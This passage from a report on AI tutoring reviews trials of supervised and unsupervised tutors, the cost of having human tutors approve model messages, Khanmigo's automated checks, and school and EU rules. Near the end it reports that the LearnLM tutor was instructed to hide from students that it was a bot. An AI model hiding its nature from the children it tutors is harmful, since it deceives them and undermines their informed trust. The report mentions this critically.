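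An adult listening in could have helped both children. The girl needed someone to correct the diagnosis, which a tutor in the edit scheme could do, while the boy needed someone to persuade him to begin. Amira's chief executive says independent teams have repeatedly found that the product works, and one family's experience can't refute that.

The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* describes a Stanford study that assigned 355 students in grades 1 to 5, in two school districts, to use an AI literacy tutor either independently or with support from a human tutor. The human tutors encouraged the students, fixed technical problems and built rapport. As the headline suggests, their support wasn't enough to solve the problem of motivation. That should lower expectations for a remote tutor who only approves messages, since such a tutor has even fewer ways to encourage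 a reluctant child.

Teachers may do better, because they can make the work part of the lesson. In Deer Valley, Arizona, 6,000 middle-school students had access to Goblins, a practice website whose AI tutor can chat, draw on a whiteboard and speak. Teachers chose which problems to assign to which students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half of the students solved at least two problems a week. Those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the end-of-year test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

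The comparison was not randomised, so students who practise more may have done better anyway. The usage figure is the more useful finding, though two problems a week is a low threshold. Only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for educational software.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports a randomised trial in which eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. Stronger students gained the most. The effect is much larger than the one in Tennessee, but the schools, the students and the alternatives available to them differed too much to credit the gap to the teachers alone. Leading a class also doesn't involve approving each message, so if the teachers did make the difference, they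 did it by organising how students used the model.

Access without that kind of organisation can go badly. At the University of Maryland, researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. Barshay reports that the assistant undermined students' engagement and hurt their grades. The trial's paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), reports a 0.37 standard deviation fall in final grades among sections of the same course. With only 15 professors in each group, differences in how they taught or marked could account for some of the fall. The students were also undergraduates, who can use an assistant to avoid work in ways that a child in a supervised classroom can't.

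### Direct use compared with a human tutor

On 1 December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment announced the newest of several studies comparing AI tutors with human ones. Its article, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, reports that teaching mathematics with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. This matches the ratings of tutoring replies, in which recent models nearly always identified the mistake but often left the next step unclear.

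Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan at the University of Cambridge ran a separate experiment on how students cope with hard problems. About 150 students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college attempted eight challenging mathematics questions in two 20-minute rounds. They had help from a human tutor, Khan Academy's AI tutor or a search engine with its AI features switched off. Both kinds of tutor gave hints but not answers.

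According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the experiment (2026), students with a human tutor solved the most problems and reported the largest fall in difficulty between the rounds. Students with the AI tutor said they had put more effort into the second round than those with a human tutor. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the human-tutor group and 32% of those who searched the web.

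The stress figures are less conclusive than they look. With 154 valid questionnaires, they are consistent with counts of 10 students out of 52, 3 out of 52 and 16 out of 50. The AI-tutor and human-tutor groups therefore differ by seven students, and the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 1 to 26 percentage points. The students also had help while they solved the problems, so the experiment doesn't show who could solve similar problems alone a week later.

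Students may have put in higher effort because the AI tutor kept them going, or because its hints were less useful and they struggled. Ennion thinks the AI tool helped students persist, while teachers were better at noticing and adjusting to confusion and frustration. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, suggests that human tutors may be better at motivating students, or that AI tutors offer a different kind of support.

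If Ennion is right, a supervising tutor could recover only part of the human advantage, because a tutor who approves messages in a text chat can't see a student frown. The tutor can still notice when a student sends three one-word replies in a row, and some of the LearnLM tutors did end conversations early when students had had enough.

*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains for adults preparing for the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. This means that once the researchers adjusted for starting scores, any difference fell within limits they treated as negligible. The study also included a group with no tutoring. The human tutors taught one-to-one in live video calls. Both kinds of tutor could see the student's mistakes on a first test, but not the questions on the second.

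That is a demanding comparison, and the model worked without a tutor between it and the student. The paper's results for individual AI tutors are less certain than its overall result, because the researchers tested each one separately without correcting for the number of tests. People applying to graduate school also have a strong reason to keep answering, whereas the students in Tennessee were in remedial sessions that their schools had scheduled. Together, the two studies suggest that a current model can teach well enough without supervision when the student wants to learn, and that its main weakness in schools is that many students don't take part.

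### What Stanford's reviews conclude

Stanford researchers published two overviews in 2026. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers and found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. None of those 20 papers measured effects on school students in the United States. Much of the wider research involved adults, lasted as little as 20 minutes or measured only short-term results.

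They found that AI improved students' work while students had access to it, but results were mixed once it was removed. Tools that led students through steps looked more promising than general chatbots. They also concluded that automated feedback and diagnostics can improve human tutors' teaching and their students' results, particularly when the tutors are less experienced or lower-rated.

The second overview is *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, the August brief from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator. It argues that the proven intensive tutoring programmes are led by people and depend on "a relationship that keeps students showing up and engaged". The centre's director, Susanna Loeb, told LA School Report that no solid research shows AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States, and that the biggest finding so far is very low take-up.

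The evidence for tools that support tutors looks stronger than the evidence for direct use, partly because researchers had hardly tested direct use in American schools. The review by Fesler and colleagues used papers collected by October 2025, before the results from Tennessee or the LearnLM trial came out. Loeb co-wrote that review and also worked on Tutor CoPilot, so these judgments are not fully independent of the trial that supports them.

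Even if people should lead tutoring, it also doesn't follow that a person should approve the model's messages. A tutor can more easily build a relationship that keeps a child coming back by leading the conversation, as with Tutor CoPilot, than by mostly approving a model's messages. Seeing the same tutor each week also helps, but the children in the Tutor CoPilot trial usually didn't have the same one.

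Matthew Kraft, an economist at Brown University who wasn't involved in the brief, agrees that lasting relationships help with motivation. But he told Education Week (2026) that personalised learning can succeed without them, and that evidence from adaptive software is promising where schools organise its use well.

### The price of supervision, and some substitutes

Students in the LearnLM trial had about two sessions a week. At that rate, 38 school weeks would cost about £65 per student, based on the £0.861 per session estimated from Eedi's simulation. The model alone would cost about 30p.

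Sixty-five pounds a year is cheap for tutoring, but it still requires recruiting tutors. With 100,000 students, the platform would need to handle 200,000 sessions a week. If these were spread evenly over 25 hours of lessons and each tutor handled 41 an hour, nearly 200 tutors would have to be on duty at any moment. The actual number would be higher, because demand would have peaks and tutors probably couldn't sustain that rate.

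Software can do part of the checking. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes how Khan Academy checks Khanmigo's conversations automatically. One component moderates what students write, and another, the Math Agent, analyses the student's steps and helps keep the tutor's mathematics correct. Students and teachers complained about the wait these checks caused.

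While trying to speed up the system, the team found that the Math Agent was sending Khanmigo long-winded advice. They changed the Math Agent's prompt to focus on checking the mathematics, and Khanmigo gave away the final answer 85.5% less often. If it had been doing so in 10 of every 100 replies, it would now do so in one or two. A human reviewer could have deleted those answers one at a time, but changing the prompt prevented most of them at no extra cost per student.

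Human tutors could also step in only when a student needs them. Groot, who co-led the LearnLM trial, suggested in an article carried by the American broadcaster KRDO that AI could be a "front line" tutor, with people taking over when a student derails the conversation or has a misconception the AI can't correct. She argued that human tutors can't talk with thousands of students at once.

Calling in a tutor only when a student needs one would use tutors' time well if the software could detect that need. It can easily detect when a student makes the same mistake three times or asks for a person, but has more trouble when a student politely agrees with everything and understands none of it. Models are still unreliable at identifying misconceptions. The student may also have read a bad message before the tutor is called.

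A school could reasonably choose different arrangements for different students. Using the model without a tutor seems defensible for older, motivated students if the tool is well tested and the questions are vetted. Young children, students who are far behind and students who rarely reply have more to gain from a person, though that person might do more good by starting conversations than by approving drafts. For inexperienced tutors, the better-supported option is to let them lead, with the model offering suggestions.

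### What the rules say in late 2026

Most rules for AI in schools depend on who uses the tool or what the tool decides. They don't mention tutors who approve a model's messages, so the right-hand column below is partly interpretation.

| Rule | Model answers the student directly | Tutor reviews each message |
|---|---|---|
| New York City ban | Not allowed in elementary and middle schools | Probably allowed when the tutor is the only user |
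| Los Angeles moratorium | Not allowed for any student | Probably allowed when the tutor is the only user |
| England's product safety standards | Apply | Apply, though some fit direct use better |
| EU duty of human oversight | Applies if the system evaluates students | Same test, and review could help to meet the duty |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Applies | Unclear |

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. The restrictions would seem to rule out a chatbot such as Khanmigo for the students they cover, but not a tool such as Tutor CoPilot, which only the tutor operates. The edit scheme is harder to classify because the student never opens an AI tool, but a model writes most of what they read and receives everything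 they type. A tutoring company would be wise to ask the district whether the scheme is allowed before assuming that the tutor's approval is enough.

England's Department for Education is encouraging AI tutors. According to *DFE Backs AI Tutoring To Close The Attainment Gap*, by Third Space Learning, a company that sells tutoring, the department planned trials in secondary schools from autumn 2026 and wants tools available to schools by the end of 2027. The education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, said that the tools would never replace human connection. Teachers are to help design them, alongside AI laboratories and technology companies, but the plan as described doesn't require teachers or anyone else to read the tools' messages.

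The department's product safety standards cover filtering, monitoring, privacy and testing, among other things. In January 2026 the department added sections on children's cognitive and emotional development, which mostly concern the risks of a child talking to a chatbot, such as depending on it for answers or company. A reviewing tutor reduces some of these risks, but the standards don't appear to exempt a product because a tutor reads its output. The privacy questions are the same with or without a tutor, since the student's words still go to the model.

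More evidence is due before the tools are. Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces randomised trials in English secondary schools for spring and summer 2027:

- Year 9 students will use Gemini's guided learning mode for mathematics homework over six weeks.
- Year 10 students will revise science with a guided chatbot, a standard one or no AI, and take a test without help one to two weeks later.
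- Year 9 students will learn biology with or without AI and take a test about three weeks later.

The delayed tests should show whether students remember what they learned, which the trials of supervised tutoring have hardly measured. None of the three is designed to test a tutor's review of the model's messages.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results are used to steer a student's learning. A tool that judges whether the student has understood and chooses the next lesson is probably high-risk, while one that only helps to phrase an explanation of 15 − 6 probably isn't. Many tutoring products do both, so whether they count as high-risk depends on the whole product rather than on the reply alone.

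Even for a high-risk system, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each output. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and they must be aware of the risk of automation bias. A tutor's approval would therefore be poor evidence of oversight if the tutor approved every draft without reading it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would postpone them to December 2027 at the latest.

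Under a separate rule, the provider of any AI system meant to interact directly with people, whether or not it is high-risk, must make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A chatbot that tutors students in the EU therefore could not follow the instruction LearnLM was given to hide that it was a bot. If a tutor approves each message, a company could argue that the student is dealing with a person who uses a writing tool. That argument is stronger for Tutor CoPilot, where the tutor asks for suggestions, than for LearnLM, which drafted every message.
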